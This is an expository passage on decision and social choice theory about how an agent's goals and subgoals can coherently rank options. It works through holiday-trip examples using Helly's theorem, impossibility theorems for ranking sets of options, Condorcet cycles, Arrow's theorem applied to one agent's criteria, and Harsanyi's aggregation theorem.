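Stated utilities are harder than an order to reconcile with the options. Suppose a third traveller has city trips worth between 9 and 10, mountain trips worth between 2 and 4, and coast trips worth between 0 and 1. She assigns the goals themselves utilities of 1 for city, 0.9 for mountains and 0 for coast. The order matches her options. Are there beliefs under which the numbers match too?

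To convert her stated utilities to the scale of the options, we multiply them by a positive number a and add a number b. Any two of the goals cause no trouble:

- City and mountains fit with a = 60 and b = −51, which makes them worth 9 and 3.
- City and coast fit with a = 9 and b = 0.5, which makes them worth 9.5 and 0.5.
- Mountains and coast fit with a = 3 and b = 0.5, which makes them worth 3.2 and 0.5.

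Yet no single pair of numbers a and b works for all three. By putting mountains at 0.9, she implies that a mountain trip is as good as a 0.9 chance of a city trip with a coast trip otherwise. On the scale of her options, such a gamble is worth at least 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, and no mountain trip is worth more than 4. The position of mountains between coast and city is

(value of mountains − value of coast) / (value of city − value of coast),

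and it is highest when she expects the best mountain trip, the worst city trip and the worst coast trip. Even then it is only (4 − 0)/(9 − 0) = 4/9. At the other extreme it is (2 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 1/9. She could coherently have put mountains anywhere from 1/9 to 4/9.

A new option can remove the conflict. If she discovers a mountain trip worth 9, the highest possible position becomes 1, so 0.9 is possible. A city trip worth only 4 would have the same effect, because she might then value city at 4. A new goal can't help in this way, because it adds one more range that the same a and b have to satisfy.

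A diagram can show the general test. Each goal has a vertical segment, placed at its stated utility on the horizontal axis, that runs from the utility of its worst option to the utility of its best. The levels agree for some beliefs if a single rising straight line crosses every segment. The line's slope is a and its height at zero is b. With only two goals, whose stated utilities differ, some line always crosses both segments, so the levels agree for some beliefs if one such line rises. No straight line crosses all three of the third traveller's segments, at 0, 0.9 and 1, because the middle one is too low.

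With ten goals, testing every group of three makes tests on larger groups unnecessary. This follows from a theorem that Luis Santaló proved in 1942. Bárány, Dillon and colleagues (2024) state it in *Piercing intersecting convex sets*: if, for every three of a finite collection of parallel segments in the plane, some line crosses all three, then one line crosses the whole collection.

The proof uses Helly's theorem, which is about convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Bárány and Kalai (2021) state in *Helly-type Problems* that, given at least d + 1 convex sets in d-dimensional space, if every d + 1 of them have a point in common, then a single point is common to all of them.

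We can apply Helly's theorem by treating each possible line as a point (a, b) in a second plane. A goal with stated utility s, worst option L and best option H allows the lines for which L ≤ as + b ≤ H. Their points form a convex strip between two parallel lines. Because the plane has two dimensions, all the strips have a common point if every three of them do. Checking pairs is not enough, because three strips can cross in pairs, like the sides of a triangle, without all three sharing a point.

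Santaló's line may slope downwards, and a falling line would reverse the agent's preferences. We therefore add the half-plane of points with a > 0 as one more convex set. The groups of three now consist either of three strips or of two strips and the half-plane. So the stated utilities of any number of goals are compatible with the options if

- every three goals have some line through their segments, and
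- every two goals have a rising line.

For ten goals this means 120 triples and 45 pairs. A computer can also search for a and b directly by solving a small linear program.

An agent whose goals cannot all fit her options at the same time may still be nearly coherent. By a refinement of Helly's theorem, if a share α of all groups of d + 1 convex sets in d dimensions have a common point, then some point belongs to at least a share 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(d+1)) of the sets. Bárány and Kalai credit this sharp version to Kalai's work of 1984. For our strips, cut off where a is zero, d is 2. If 90 per cent of the triples of an agent's goals can fit her options, then at least 53 per cent of her goals can fit them at the same time. If half the triples can, at least 20 per cent of the goals can. The true share may be much higher.

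The test assumes only that a goal is worth no more than its best option and no less than its worst, so it applies whether the agent, her employer or her brother will pick the trip. Because this rule is so weak, the test is lenient. If the third traveller had put mountains at 0.4, she would have passed, because some beliefs make a mountain trip worth the 3.6 or more needed for that figure. She might still reject those beliefs if asked.

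### Ranking sets of options without probabilities

An agent may be able to list the trips that "city" covers and rank them from best to worst, but be unable to say how likely each one is. Economists call her problem ranking sets of objects. They ask how a ranking of options should extend to sets of options, and a goal that covers several trips is such a set.

How a preference between options should extend to sets of options depends on what will happen to the set. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) survey this literature in *Ranking Sets of Objects*. For two objects x and y, of which x is better, they defend six different rankings of {x}, {y} and {x, y}. Someone who prefers a trip to Vienna to a trip to Milan will rank the pair between the two single trips if chance decides which one she gets. If she decides herself, the pair is as good as Vienna alone. The pair is better than Vienna alone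 if she thinks her taste might change before she decides, or if she likes both trips and will get both.

The results that follow concern the reading that Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, call complete uncertainty. The agent will get exactly one option from the set, has no influence on which, and has no probabilities. Two conditions seem natural for her:

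- Dominance: adding an option that is better than everything in a set makes the set strictly better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set strictly worse.
- Independence for sets: if A ≻ B and the option x is in neither set, then A with x added is at least as good as B with x added. The strict version requires A with x to be strictly better.

Independence for sets resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but is a different condition. Their axiom concerns mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportion. When we add an option to two sets of different sizes, the option need not be equally likely in both.

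### Three options

Barberà and Pattanaik (1984) showed in *Extending an order on a set to the power set* that dominance and strict independence contradict each other whenever there are at least three options.

By dominance, adding the worse option y to {x} makes the set worse, so {x} ≻ {x, y}. Under strict independence, adding z to both sets preserves this ranking, so {x, z} ≻ {x, y, z}.

By dominance again, adding the better option y to {z} improves the set, so {y, z} ≻ {z}. By strict independence, adding x to both sets preserves this ranking, so {x, y, z} ≻ {x, z}, which is the opposite of what we just derived.

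The argument does not require that the agent can compare every pair of sets, or that her preferences between sets are transitive. If there are more than three options, the argument applies to any three of them. If there are only two, the ranking {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} satisfies both conditions.

A person can value sets by their average or by their best option without difficulty, because each of these rules breaks one of the conditions. Suppose the traveller who gives Vienna 10, the Dolomites 7 and Milan 2 regards all the trips in a set as equally likely, and so values the set by its average. Maly (2021) notes in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that the average satisfies dominance. Vienna alone is worth 10, and Vienna with the Dolomites is worth 8.5. If we add Milan to both sets, the first falls to 6 and the second to about 6.3, so her preference reverses, which even the weaker form of independence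 forbids. The reversal is not a mistake, because Milan has a probability of one half in the set of two trips and one third in the set of three, so adding it lowers the value of the smaller set more.

If the Dolomites were worth 4 to her, this reversal would not occur, but another would. The Dolomites with Milan would be worth 3 and Milan alone 2, but adding Vienna to each would raise the first set to about 5.3 and the second to 6. Averaging avoids both reversals only if the Dolomites are worth exactly 6, halfway between Milan and Vienna, and even then it produces ties that violate the strict condition. With unequal probabilities, the required value is different, but there is still only one. An agent who follows Jeffrey's formula will therefore usually break independence for sets with as few as three options.

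The maximum violates one half of dominance. When the traveller picks her own trip, adding Milan to a set that contains Vienna leaves the value at 10, although Milan is worse than Vienna. The other half holds, since adding a better option always raises the maximum. The weaker form of independence also holds, because adding the same trip to two sets can make their best trips equal but can't reverse their order. Strict independence fails because the best trips can become equal. The Dolomites are better than Milan, but once we add Vienna to each, both sets are worth 10.

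Ranking sets by their total value would satisfy strict independence, since adding the same trip to two sets changes both totals by the same amount. It would break dominance, because adding Milan to Vienna raises the total from 10 to 12. Totals suit a traveller who will take every trip in the set. Maly observes that the reasons for the two conditions therefore conflict, since dominance fits averages and independence fits the sums by which people value bundles. He thinks both are reasonable when every element may affect the quality of a set but nobody knows how much.

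### Six options

Strict independence may seem too strong, since adding an option to two sets could plausibly make them equally good. The weaker form allows this, and it removes the contradiction for three, four and five options, but not for six or more. Kannai and Peleg (1984) proved in *A note on the extension of an order on a set* that if an agent ranks at least six options without ties, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets of those options satisfies both dominance and the weaker form of independence. The same is true when some options are tied, as long as at least six differ in rank.

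Their proof first shows that, under these conditions, every set is exactly as good as the set of just its best and worst options. We take a set whose members, from best to worst, are a₁, a₂, ..., aₖ, with k at least 3. If we start from {a₁} and add ever worse options, dominance gives {a₁} ≻ {a₁, ..., aₖ₋₁}. If we then add aₖ to both sides, independence implies that {a₁, aₖ} is at least as good as the whole set. Similarly, if we start from {aₖ} and add ever better options, dominance gives {a₂, ..., aₖ} ≻ {aₖ}. If we then add a₁ to both sides, independence implies that the whole set is at least as good as {a₁, aₖ}, so the two are equally good.

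The lemma is already a strong claim about goals. It implies that if the worst city trip is Milan and the best is Vienna, then the goal "city" is equally good whether the other twenty cities are all nearly as good as Vienna or all nearly as bad as Milan.

The rest of the proof uses the six trips from the first holiday example. From best to worst, they are Vienna, the Dolomites, Crete, Milan, the Tatras and Brittany. Would the agent prefer Crete or the uncertain set {Dolomites, Tatras}?

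Suppose she prefers {Crete} to {Dolomites, Tatras}. If we add Brittany to both sides, independence implies that {Crete, Brittany} is at least as good as {Dolomites, Tatras, Brittany}. The lemma lets us add every trip between the best and worst of each set without changing the set's value, so {Crete, Milan, Tatras, Brittany} is at least as good as the same set with the Dolomites added. But the Dolomites are better than all four trips, so dominance implies that the larger set is strictly better. This is a contradiction, so she can't prefer Crete.

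Since her ranking is complete, {Dolomites, Tatras} must then be at least as good as Crete, and so strictly better than Milan. Adding Vienna to both sides makes {Vienna, Dolomites, Tatras} at least as good as {Vienna, Milan}. Filling in the trips between again makes {Vienna, Dolomites, Crete, Milan, Tatras} at least as good as {Vienna, Dolomites, Crete, Milan}. But the Tatras are worse than the other four trips, so dominance requires the larger set to be strictly worse. Both answers to the question about Crete therefore lead to a contradiction.

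Peter Fishburn pointed out to Kannai and Peleg that dominance easily excludes additive rules and that independence easily excludes averaging ones. They were surprised that the two together exclude every other rule as well. One rule, for example, compares the best options in each set and uses the worst options only to break ties. It satisfies dominance, but Maly shows how it breaks independence. In our trip example, it ranks {Crete, Brittany} above {Milan} because Crete is better than Milan. If we add Vienna to both sets, Vienna becomes the best option in each, and the tie-break puts {Milan, Vienna} first because Brittany is worse than Milan.

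### Where the thresholds lie

Six is the smallest number of options for which the theorem holds. Maly cites a 1988 proof by Taradas Bandyopadhyay that a suitable ranking always exists for five or fewer. With exactly six, the agent can satisfy both conditions for the other 62 sets if she doesn't have to rank the set of her two worst options, {Tatras, Brittany}.

Other conditions have other thresholds. Barberà and colleagues consider neutrality, which requires that the ranking of two sets depend only on how their members compare. Replacing the trips with others in the same relative order would therefore change nothing. Neutrality is a natural condition for an agent who has only an ordering of the options. Under it, she has to answer the question about Crete the same way in every similar case, deciding whether a middling option is better than a set of one better and one worse option. Either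 answer leads to a contradiction with only four options.

| Conditions on the ranking of sets | Impossible from |
|---|---|
| Dominance and strict independence | 3 options |
| Dominance, independence and neutrality, with a complete and transitive ranking | 4 options |
| Dominance and independence, with a complete and transitive ranking | 6 options |
| Dominance and independence, with an incomplete ranking allowed | never |

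Arrow's theorem on combining rankings also begins to apply at three options, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo's results on composed agents change at three outcomes.

Geist and Endriss used a computer to search for the number of options at which combinations of conditions become inconsistent. They proved that, for conditions of a certain logical form, an impossibility for some number of options also holds for every larger number, so a finite check is enough to establish a general theorem. They then took 20 conditions from the literature and tried about a million combinations for up to eight options. The search produced 84 impossibility theorems, none of which would remain true with a condition removed or with fewer options. One of them showed that a combination of conditions was inconsistent, although a paper published in 2000 had claimed the opposite. Another economist had already found an error in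 that paper, but not the impossibility.

The last row of the table shows how an agent without probabilities can avoid the contradiction while giving up the least. Kannai and Peleg give a ranking that satisfies both conditions for any finite number of options. It ranks A at least as high as B if A's best option is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. This ranking does not compare Crete with {Dolomites, Tatras}, which is the comparison that led to the contradiction. Someone with no idea whether she would end up in the Dolomites or the Tatras might well decline to compare that prospect with Crete.

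### Trees and overlapping goals

Both impossibility theorems assume that the agent ranks every non-empty set of options. With six trips, the agent would have to rank 63 sets, which is more than the number of goals most people have. Maly studies what happens when the ranking covers only some of the sets. If no two of the ranked sets overlap, for instance, an agent can always satisfy both conditions.

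The same holds for any hierarchy that forms a tree, in which two goals either have no options in common or one contains all the options of the other. Independence never applies in a tree. Applying it would require two different goals A and B, along with the goals "A with x" and "B with x". The last two share x, so one must contain the other, and therefore A must lie inside B or B inside A. If A lies inside B, then B and "A with x" overlap, but neither contains the other, because B lacks x and "A with x" lacks some of B's options. A tree does not allow this, and the same argument applies if B lies inside A. The only remaining condition is dominance, which the average satisfies.

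Dominance and strict independence can conflict when goals cut across one another. For example, an agent might prefer Vienna to the Dolomites and the Dolomites to Milan. "City" covers Vienna and Milan, "Italy" covers the Dolomites and Milan, and "somewhere on the night train" might cover Vienna and the Dolomites. Together with "a holiday", which covers all three trips, and the single trips to Vienna and Milan, these are exactly the six sets in Barberà and Pattanaik's proof. An agent with these ordinary goals can't satisfy both conditions. If she has no view on one of the six, the proof no longer applies.

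For larger collections of overlapping goals, it can be very hard to tell whether a suitable ranking exists. Maly reports that the problem is NP-complete, with either form of independence, when the order of the options is given and the ranking of the sets must be complete. We can therefore check a proposed ranking quickly, but with every known method, the work of finding one or showing that none exists grows explosively in the worst cases. When the agent has cardinal utilities for her options and her goals do not overlap, the corresponding question about her stated utilities reduces to whether a straight line can cross a row of segments.

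## Several higher goals ranking the same options

Higher goals can be criteria that each rank all the options, as culture, quiet and cost do for the holidaymaker. Suppose their full rankings are:

| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Vienna | Dolomites | Tatras |
| Quiet | Dolomites | Tatras | Vienna |
| Cost | Tatras | Vienna | Dolomites |

She considers the goals equally important, so she prefers whichever of two trips does better on more of them. Vienna beats the Dolomites on culture and cost, the Dolomites beat the Tatras on culture and quiet, and the Tatras beat Vienna on quiet and cost. Her ranking on each goal is transitive, but majority rule combines the three rankings into a cycle. No utility function can represent these preferences, because Vienna would need a higher utility than the Dolomites, the Dolomites a higher one than the Tatras, and the Tatras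 a higher one than Vienna.

The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, with voters in place of goals. It is a problem for someone who has to choose, because the result depends on the order in which she compares the options. If she compares two trips first and then compares the winner with the third, the third trip always wins.

If the goals rank three trips at random, the probability of a cycle is only 1/18. Quiet and cost can together rank the trips in 36 ways, whatever the ranking by culture. A cycle occurs only if one of these two rankings is the culture ranking with its first trip moved to the end, and the other is the culture ranking with its last trip moved to the front. This happens in two of the 36 ways.

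The risk that no option beats all the others grows with the number of options. Let a, b and c be random numbers between 0 and 1 for how well a trip does on each of the three goals. Another random trip is worse on at least two goals, and so loses to it, with probability ab + ac + bc − 2abc. With n trips, the chance that one of them beats all the others is n times the average of (ab + ac + bc − 2abc)^(n−1). This is 17/18 for three trips, 8/9 for four and 21/25 for five, so the chance that no trip beats all the others is about 6 per cent, 11 per cent and 16 per cent. That chance approaches 1 as n grows. Adding goals matters less, since with three trips the chance of a cycle is only about 9 per cent even for a very large number of goals.

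Real goals do not rank options at random, and some patterns in their rankings rule cycles out. With three trips and an odd number of goals, there can be no cycle if one trip, say the Dolomites, never comes last. In a cycle, a majority of the goals would rank some other trip, A, above the Dolomites. Those goals would all put the third trip last, because the Dolomites never come last. The same majority would then rank A above the third trip, but a cycle requires a majority to rank the third trip above A. The table above does not meet this condition, because each trip comes last once.

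### May's experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that people produce such cycles when they choose by several criteria. He tested this in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners x, y and z. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. The students saw two partners at a time and could not declare a tie.

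Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27 per cent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x, each time picking the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. If all the students had answered at random, about 15 would have produced cycles, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cyclic. But roughly half of those cycles would have run in the opposite direction, whereas all 17 ran the way majority rule predicts. The other 45 students did not cycle, so they were not simply counting criteria. They may have given one criterion more weight than the others, or used a different method altogether.

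May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function, ordinal or cardinal, describes people's preferences even approximately. Others attributed such cycles to error. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair drawn from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. He found over 300 cycles each time, but more than 90 per cent of those in the first round did not recur, and the rest involved crimes that the students considered almost equally serious. Rose blamed carelessness and the ban on ties. But he did not choose the crimes to make criteria conflict, so his results don't explain why May's cycles all ran in the same direction.

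In a more recent test, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for short-term and for long-term relationships. All four models of transitive preference explained the choices better than the four models that allow cycles. Some people therefore count criteria when the criteria are few and stated side by side, but most people probably do not choose a partner that way.

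### Arrow's theorem for one agent

Majority rule is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining the rankings of several people meets a few modest conditions. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies the same question to criteria by treating each criterion as if it were a person with a ranking of the alternatives. For an agent with several goals, we are looking for a rule that takes each goal's ranking of the options and produces an overall ranking. The conditions, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), are:

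- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result however the goals rank the options.
- Ordering: the overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if every goal ranks x strictly above y, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of x and y depends only on how each goal ranks x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no goal whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.

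Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three options. (We assume more than one goal, but finitely many.) The fourth condition limits what information the rule may use. Its name makes it easy to confuse with the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

One of several proofs uses the cycle from the holiday example. Call a group of goals decisive if, for any options x and y, the overall ranking puts x above y whenever every goal in the group does. By weak Pareto, all the goals together are decisive. We can show that any decisive group with more than one goal contains a smaller decisive group.

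Divide a decisive group into two parts, G and H, and suppose the goals rank the trips as follows:

- Goals in G: Vienna, Dolomites, Tatras
- Goals in H: Dolomites, Tatras, Vienna
- Any remaining goals: Tatras, Vienna, Dolomites

G and H both rank the Dolomites above the Tatras. Since they are decisive together, the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts Vienna above the Tatras, it agrees with G on that pair and disagrees with every other goal. If it doesn't, it ranks the Tatras at least as high as Vienna. By transitivity it then ranks the Dolomites above Vienna, which agrees with H and disagrees with every other goal.

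A group of goals that prevails against all the others on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. Suppose a group G prevails in ranking Vienna above the Tatras. Suppose also that the goals in G rank Vienna above the Tatras and the Tatras above the Dolomites, while all other goals rank the Tatras above both. Overall, Vienna beats the Tatras because G prevails on that pair, and the Tatras beat the Dolomites by weak Pareto, so Vienna beats the Dolomites. The other goals can compare Vienna with the Dolomites in any way, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, Vienna beats the Dolomites whenever every goal in G ranks it higher. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

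So either G or H is decisive, and we can keep dividing until a single goal is left. That goal is a dictator.

Every step of the proof needs a third option, because transitivity connects two comparisons. With only two options, majority rule satisfies all the conditions. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), D'Antoni proved Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox for rankings without ties, and Livson and Prokopenko extended the proof to all rankings.

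### Do the conditions fit a single mind?

Okasha is interested in how scientists choose between theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for this choice: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought scientists could rationally weight these differently, so there were many acceptable methods and no way to single one out. But if Arrow's conditions apply to criteria, no method is acceptable.

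Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of an unrestricted domain. The simplicity of a given theory is fixed, unlike a voter's opinion of a candidate, and a ranking by quiet would hardly ever put Vienna above the Tatras. Morreau (2013) makes this case in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* with Toy Science, a miniature model of theories and criteria for which he finds an unrestricted domain inappropriate. But some versions of Arrow's theorem need only a "rich" domain, one with enough variety in the rankings. Toy Science has rich domains, so these versions still restrict what a rule can do.

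The holidaymaker might go further and say that she needs an answer only for the three rankings she actually has. Any overall ranking that respects weak Pareto would then do, and every possible ranking respects it here, because her goals do not all agree on any pair. If she chose the order Vienna, Dolomites, Tatras, culture would technically be a dictator, but a harmless one. Aanund Hylland made this point about voters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a single case, a dictator may just be someone who happened to be on the winning side every time. However, such a ranking would not tell her how to choose next year, when prices will have changed.

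She could also deliberately let one goal be the dictator. If she ranks trips by cost, breaks ties by quiet, and breaks any remaining ties by culture, her rule satisfies all the other conditions. A dictator overrides other people's wishes, which is objectionable in politics, but nobody is wronged if one of her own goals outranks the rest. Okasha considers the scientific equivalent, in which fit with the data comes first and the other criteria only break ties. He objects that the order of the other criteria is unclear, and that data contain noise, so the theory with the closest fit is often not the best. The holidaymaker's problem is that a trip costing one euro less would win however little quiet and culture it offered.

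Relaxing the ordering condition does not help much. Suppose she requires only strict preference, not indifference, to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that then satisfies the other conditions has a group of "oligarchs", which here are goals. The overall ranking puts x strictly above y if all the oligarchs do, and never does so if any of them ranks y strictly above x. If all three of her goals are oligarchs, she has no strict preference between any two of the trips. Allowing an incomplete ranking has much the same result. She can rank x above y only when all the goals do, which is consistent but doesn't help her choose between these trips. Looking only for the best option, without ranking the rest, does not help either, because, as Okasha notes, similar impossibility theorems apply once the choices have to meet some reasonable consistency conditions.

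Independence of irrelevant alternatives is perhaps the easiest condition for a single agent to reject. In the Borda count, a trip gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, which gives all three trips three points. Suppose the Dolomites become cheaper than Vienna but remain more expensive than the Tatras. Vienna falls to two points while the Tatras keep three, so the Tatras now rank above Vienna, although the order of these two is unchanged under every goal. This looks like a defect in an election, but for a person weighing her own goals, one could argue that a trip's position among the others is a rough sign of how good it is. It's a poor sign if the list of trips is arbitrary.

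Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that a more nuanced account of what rationality requires of scientists avoids Okasha's conclusion. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that the problem is a lack of information but disagrees about where information is lacking. Okasha replies to two critics, Morreau and Jacob Stegenga, in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, considers grades as an alternative to rankings.

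Grades show what information the rankings might lack. Suppose the holidaymaker grades each trip as excellent, good, fair or poor on each goal, then ranks trips by their middle grade. A trip's middle grade depends only on its own grades, so cycles are impossible and other trips can't affect how two trips compare. But she must be able to judge whether "good" for quiet is better than "fair" for cost, and her three rankings contain no such comparison.

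### Majorities of majorities

Arrow's theorem does not apply to two options, but two options can still cause trouble when the hierarchy has more than two levels. Suppose the holidaymaker is choosing between Vienna and the Dolomites, and each of her goals has three subgoals:

| Goal | Subgoals on which Vienna is better | Subgoals on which the Dolomites are better |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | museums, concerts | crafts |
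| Cost | fare, hotel | meals |
| Quiet | none | noise, air, crowds |

If she judges each goal by the majority of its subgoals, Vienna wins on culture and cost and the Dolomites win on quiet, so Vienna wins on most of the goals. But Vienna is better on only four of the nine subgoals, so counting the subgoals directly would put the Dolomites ahead by five to four.

Neither count breaks any of Arrow's conditions. They conflict because the staged vote keeps only the winner under each goal, so a narrow win on culture counts as much as a unanimous win on quiet. With more levels, an even smaller minority can win. If each level has groups of three, 8 of 27 subgoals are enough, or 16 of 81 with one more level. If four of nine subgoals favour Vienna and the nine are grouped at random, Vienna wins the staged vote in 27 of 126 cases, or about 21 per cent.

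How she groups her subgoals can therefore decide where she goes. She might reasonably put concerts under quiet, as a form of rest, and crowds under culture, because they spoil museums. Culture and quiet would then each favour the Dolomites by two to one, so the Dolomites would win, even though she had not changed her mind about any subgoal.

### Comparing sizes across goals

Counting wins ignores how large they are. Suppose that the goals score the original three trips as follows, in agreement with their rankings:

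| Goal | Vienna | Dolomites | Tatras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Cost | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 18 |

Adding the scores ranks the Tatras first. The ranking is transitive because the totals are numbers, and each trip's total depends only on its own scores. The method's weakness is that the ranking depends on the units used for each goal. Doubling all the culture scores only changes their unit, but Vienna then wins with 25.

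The economist Amartya Sen worked out in the 1970s which kinds of information allow a rule to satisfy Arrow's other conditions. Okasha sets out the results, which depend on how far one can change the scores without changing what they mean:

| Scores | Changes that lose no information | Do suitable rules exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | any change to a goal's scores that keeps their order | no |
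| Cardinal, not comparable | a separate unit and zero for each goal | no |
| Ratio, not comparable | a separate unit for each goal, with a fixed zero | only if no score can be negative |
| Cardinal, comparable | one unit and one zero for all goals together | yes |
| Absolute | none | yes |

Cardinal scores alone don't help, because independence requires a rule to rank any two options using only the scores of those two. If we can choose each goal's unit and zero freely, we can always score the better of two trips 1 and the worse 0 on that goal. The scores then show only the order, as with the utilities of 1 and 0 for two broad goals, so Arrow's theorem applies again. If the goals share a unit, a lead of 6 on culture remains twice a lead of 3 on cost, and a rule can use that ratio.

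With ratio scores, a rule can multiply instead of adding. Doubling the culture scores doubles every trip's product, so the ranking does not change. Okasha's example of multiplication is Bayesian inference, which ranks hypotheses by their prior probability (how plausible they were before the evidence) times their likelihood (how probable they made the evidence). Probabilities are measured on an absolute scale, which is more than multiplication requires. If hypothesis A has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.2, while B has 0.3 and 0.5, the products are 0.12 and 0.15, so B ranks higher. If B's likelihood were 0.3, its product would be 0.09 and A would rank higher, even though the order on each criterion would be the same.

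Even when scores can be compared across goals, there are many rules for combining them. One could add the scores, add them with weights, or rank each trip by its lowest score. Okasha concludes that solving Arrow's problem this way brings back Kuhn's, in which many methods are acceptable and none is obviously best.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Lotteries narrow the choice. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about individuals and society that we can restate for an agent and her goals. Its premises are:

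- Each goal's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which gives the goal a utility function u₁, ..., uₙ.
- The agent's overall preferences over lotteries also satisfy the axioms, which gives her a utility function U.
- A Pareto condition holds for lotteries as well as for sure options. If every goal is indifferent between two of them, so is she, and if at least one goal favours the first and none favours the second, she prefers the first.

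It follows that

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + ... + wₙuₙ(x),

with positive weights and up to the addition of a constant. A preference over lotteries is not something that culture can literally have. We can read the first premise as describing how the agent would choose between lotteries if she cared about nothing but culture.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains why the utilities add up, and its argument carries over to two goals. Suppose one trip scores 20 on culture and 0 on quiet, and another scores 0 on culture and 20 on quiet. A coin toss between them has an expected score of 10 on each goal. On each goal, it is therefore as good as a trip that is certain to score 10 on both, so by the Pareto condition the agent is indifferent between the coin toss and that trip. Because she maximises expected utility, she values the coin toss at the average of her utilities for the first two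 trips, so she must value the certain trip at that average too. The same holds for any trips and any probabilities, and only a weighted sum preserves averages in this way.

The holidaymaker might value balance, and so prefer a trip with some culture and some quiet to a coin toss that is bound to leave her without one or the other. She could then give up a premise, most likely the Pareto condition for lotteries, since the two options rank equally on each goal taken alone. Or she could keep all the premises and accept that balance is a goal of its own, which her list of goals left out. This second reply is more plausible for one person's goals than for the members of a society, because her list was only an attempt to describe what she cares about.

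The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is harmless when all the goals belong to one agent with one set of beliefs, but less so when the parts are agents with their own beliefs. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers behind the model of composed agents, objects specifically to aggregating agents.

### Weights in a tree

Weighted sums remove the conflict between staged and direct counting. Suppose an agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of her goals' utilities, and each goal's utility is a weighted sum of its subgoals' utilities:

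U = Σ Wⱼ Gⱼ and Gⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢ uⱼᵢ.

Here Wⱼ is the weight of goal j, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of subgoal i within it. If we put the second formula into the first, we get

U = Σ Σ Wⱼ wⱼᵢ uⱼᵢ.

A subgoal's weight in the final result is the product of the weights on the path down to it, however many levels there are. If culture has a weight of 0.5 and museums have a weight of 0.6 within culture, museums have a weight of 0.3 overall.

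We can check this on the nine subgoals. Suppose that, in comparable units, Vienna's lead over the Dolomites under culture is 8 for museums, 6 for concerts and −1 for crafts; under cost, 2 for the fare, 2 for the hotel and −1 for meals; and under quiet, −5 for noise, −3 for air and −4 for crowds. With equal weights, the average lead over all nine is 4/9. If we average within each goal first, we get 13/3 for culture, 1 for cost and −4 for quiet, and the average of these three is again 4/9. If we then move concerts to quiet and crowds to culture, the averages become 1 for culture, 1 for cost and −2/3 for quiet, and the overall average is still 4/9. Vienna comes out ahead each time, although the Dolomites are better on five of the nine subgoals.

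Harsanyi's theorem explains why the two calculations must agree. If the Pareto condition holds between subgoals and goals, and between goals and the overall ranking, then it also holds between subgoals and the overall ranking. By the theorem, the subgoals can therefore be weighted directly, and the products work as those weights. No other weights work unless one subgoal's utility is a weighted sum of the others, plus a constant. For example, if noise and crowds always had the same utility, only the sum of their weights would affect the overall ranking.

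The regrouping didn't change the result because every goal had three subgoals with equal weights. In general, moving a subgoal preserves the result only if the weights change so that every product of weights stays the same. People can easily miss this because they usually set weights one branch at a time, like the subjects who divided importance among company policies. If the holidaymaker always divides weight equally and adds opera as a fourth subgoal of culture, the overall weight of museums drops from 1/9 to 1/12, even though she cares about museums as much as before.

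### Where comparable units come from

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't give their values. If the agent already has overall preferences, we can work out the weights from a few of her trade-offs. Suppose she is indifferent between a trip that scores 10 on culture and 0 on cost and one that scores 0 on culture and 5 on cost. Then 10 units of culture are worth as much to her as 5 units of cost, so the weight of cost is twice that of culture. With n goals, n − 1 such comparisons fix all the weights up to a common factor. We can then test the weights against her other preferences. If she is really indifferent between the two trips but later gives up three units of cost to gain three units of culture, her trade-offs don't fit one weighted sum.

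Here the inference runs down the hierarchy, from her overall preferences to the weights of her goals. An agent who wants to work out her overall preferences from her goals has to get the units elsewhere. Sometimes a broader goal supplies them. If she wants a cheap fare and a cheap hotel only because of what she spends, she can measure both in euros. Science may offer a similar case. Okasha mentions the philosopher Ernan McMullin's view that accuracy is an end in itself, while criteria such as simplicity are valuable as signs of accuracy. The value of simplicity would then depend on how reliable a sign it is. But goals at the top of the hierarchy have no broader goal to supply the units.

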